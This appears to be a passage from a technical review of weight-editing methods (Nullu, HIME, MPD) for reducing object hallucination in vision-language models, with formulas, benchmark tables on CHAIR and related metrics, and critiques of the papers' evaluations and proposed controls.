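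The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. If the input $(2, 1)$ represented a bed that really is in the picture, the projection would remove 80% of the input's squared length because the input lies close to $v$.

HIME therefore removes only part of each direction, using a strength $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1 for each layer $\ell$:

$$N_\ell = I - c_\ell\,V_{\ell,k}V_{\ell,k}^\top$$

With $c_\ell = 0.5$, the input $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.4,\ 0.2)$ instead of $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. HIME applies $N_\ell$ to the input of the first feed-forward matrix and to the output of the last, so the edited layer also adds less along these directions.

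To decide how strongly to edit each layer, Akl and colleagues use the KL divergence to measure how much the layer's attention distribution differs between truthful and hallucinated descriptions. They edit a layer lightly if the difference is large, because they take this as a sign that it tells the descriptions apart well, and strongly if the difference is small. But a small difference could also mean that the layer has little to do with invented objects, in which case a strong edit would be misplaced. The paper is also inconsistent about which layers need the most editing, describing the middle layers as robust in the main text but as more susceptible in the appendix.

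Akl and colleagues also tested HIME on newer models, where it lowered $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ from 20.8% to 17.2% on Qwen2-VL and from 8.4% to 6.0% on Qwen3-VL. If the Qwen3-VL test used 500 captions, as their standard setup does, 12 fewer captions contained invented objects.

### Editing only some of the weights

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, argue that subtracting one description's features from the other's leaves ordinary meaning mixed in with the hallucination. Their editor, MPD, first finds the main directions $V_+$ in the truthful features, then removes them from the hallucinated features $X^-$:

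$$\tilde X = X^-\,(I - V_+V_+^\top)$$

(The printed formula puts the projection on the other side, where it would combine different descriptions instead of features, but the explanation implies this version.)

Each row of a feed-forward matrix holds the input weights of one neuron. MPD calculates how closely each row aligns with the features in $\tilde X$, selects the 6,000 closest in each layer, and removes the directions in $\tilde X$ from those rows only.

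A LLaMA-type backbone with 7 billion parameters has 11,008 feed-forward neurons per layer, so MPD edits more than half of them. MPD can also remove far more directions than Nullu. It keeps 2,500 of the 4,096 dimensions for truthful features, so it can remove up to 1,596, whereas Nullu removes four from LLaVA.

### Gains and general ability

Each cell shows $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ and BLEU. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches reference captions, and higher is better.

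| Editor | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, greedy | 20.4 / 7.1 / 15.7 | 32.4 / 12.2 / 14.6 | 22.9 / 8.6 / 15.0 |
| Nullu | 15.2 / 5.3 / 15.7 | 21.4 / 9.0 / 14.8 | 15.6 / 5.8 / 15.5 |
| HIME | 13.8 / 4.6 / 15.8 | 16.8 / 7.4 / 14.6 | 15.4 / 5.2 / 15.8 |
| MPD | 12.8 / 4.2 / 15.3 | 19.4 / 7.5 / 15.0 | 14.0 / 5.0 / 16.1 |

The two newer editors, HIME and MPD, both improve on Nullu, but it is unclear which is better. No one has tested them side by side, and a rate of 15% measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. HIME's abstract reports an average reduction of 61.8%, but its largest reduction in this table is 48%.

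The edits mostly preserved general ability in the papers' own tests. On MME, Nullu raised LLaVA's perception score from 1,246 to 1,331, and more than half of that gain came from reading text in pictures. HIME raised the score for counting objects from 118 to 156, compared with 121 for Nullu. When GPT-4V graded LLaVA's answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of only 24 pictures, Nullu and MPD improved accuracy and detail, while HIME slightly reduced detail.

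The claim that MPD avoids any loss of performance is doubtful. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, LLaVA scored 2.26 before editing, 1.61 with Nullu and 1.57 with MPD, yet the paper describes MPD's score as the highest. The claim that MPD keeps 97.4% of general ability is also hard to trace, since the LLaVA-Bench scores rise. Some of the other results contain errors. For example, in the HallusionBench table, both edited versions of mPLUG-Owl2 have the same scores as the edited versions of MiniGPT-4.

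### Changing activations or decoding instead

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene every time the model answers. VCD compares predictions for a clear and a distorted picture, and VTI shifts the model's hidden states. Zhu and colleagues timed LLaVA's answers at 3.1 seconds with greedy decoding, 3.7 with MPD, 3.9 with Nullu, 6.5 with VCD and 23.5 with OPERA. MPD and Nullu edit the weights, which adds no computation when the model answers, so their slight slowdown may come from beam search. *HaloProbe* (2026) warns that amplifying attention to the picture or suppressing language priors during decoding often makes captions repetitive or unnatural. Zhu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier weight edits. A user can switch off a decoding method for a single request, but an edit to the weights affects every request.

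### Do the removed directions carry the model's expectations?

Yang and colleagues argue that Nullu's directions represent what the language model would predict with little information from the picture. To interpret a direction, they find the words whose output vectors match it best. In LLaVA, these are mostly words about position, such as "background", "left", "nearby" and "middle". LLaVA uses such words often when the picture is distorted, and less often after the edit.

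If the edit weakened the model's association between bedrooms and chairs, the list should include words like "chair", but it includes hardly any objects. Position words are typical of sentences that add extra things to a description. For a painting of a dog, the unedited LLaVA adds a person "partially visible in the background", and the edited model doesn't. The edit may discourage such sentences without changing which objects the model associates with a room.

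Yang and colleagues also took 100 captions that Nullu had corrected and measured how closely the change in hidden states aligned with the removed directions. The average alignment was about ten times as high as for random vectors. This was almost guaranteed, because the edit works by removing those directions. A better control would remove four other directions of similar importance and check whether the captions improve just as much.

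Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, used a control of this kind for a different edit. They weakened the strongest directions in the matrices that determine attention, which they also suspect carry prior expectations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ from 31.4% to 28.6%, while weakening the same number of random directions left it at 31.3%. But the random directions were probably weaker to begin with, so changing them would have less effect regardless of what they carry. The gains on InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B were only 0.6 and 0.3 points.

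A fall in CHAIR may simply mean that the model mentions fewer objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other groups had trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and found that they named fewer kinds of object than the original. He then made the original model stop earlier, so that it mentioned the same share of the objects present as the trained versions did. For three of the four versions, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$. Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of the effect, because the trained models named fewer kinds of object without writing much less.

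Lee didn't test weight projection, but Yang and colleagues argue that Nullu works towards much the same goal as this kind of training. Their results offer some evidence against a general reduction in object mentions. They checked longer captions for objects from POPE's lists, and the table shows the percentage of present objects and of absent adversarial objects that the captions mentioned. The figures for absent objects are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall scores. The unedited models use the same type of decoding as Nullu.

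| Model | Present, before | Present, after | Absent, before | Absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 11.8 | 7.8 |

Captions from mPLUG-Owl2 mentioned more of the real objects and fewer of the absent ones, which a general drop in object mentions can't explain. The changes for the other two models were small.

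Zhu and colleagues' results on another benchmark, AMBER, are less favourable. With Nullu, MiniGPT-4's captions covered 57.7% of the objects present, down from 65.2%, while the share of captions with hallucinations rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.1%. On LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2, Nullu changed neither measure by more than 1.5 points. These figures come from a paper on a competing method, and VCD's scores for two of the models appear to have been swapped. The figures still support the concern about real objects that Akl and colleagues raise in the HIME paper, where they illustrate it with one picture but don't measure it.

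Applying Lee's method to Nullu, HIME and MPD would show more clearly whether these edits do more than make the model say less. Researchers could stop the unedited model once it has mentioned as many real objects as the edited one, then compare the rates of invented objects.

Even that wouldn't show that the edit weakens prior expectations. Researchers could test this with pairs of bedroom photographs that differ only in whether they contain a chair. If the edit weakens the expectation of a chair, the model should invent fewer chairs but still mention real ones. The edit should also have less effect on invented objects that are rare in bedrooms. If the edit just makes the model mention fewer objects, the model should mention both real and invented objects less often, whether or not they are typical of bedrooms.

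Text-only questions would also test this claim. The expectation that leads a model to invent a chair is useful when someone asks what furniture bedrooms usually contain. Nullu, HIME and MPD all change weights that the model uses for text as well as pictures, so if they suppress this expectation, answers to such questions could get worse. All three have been tested only on tasks with pictures.
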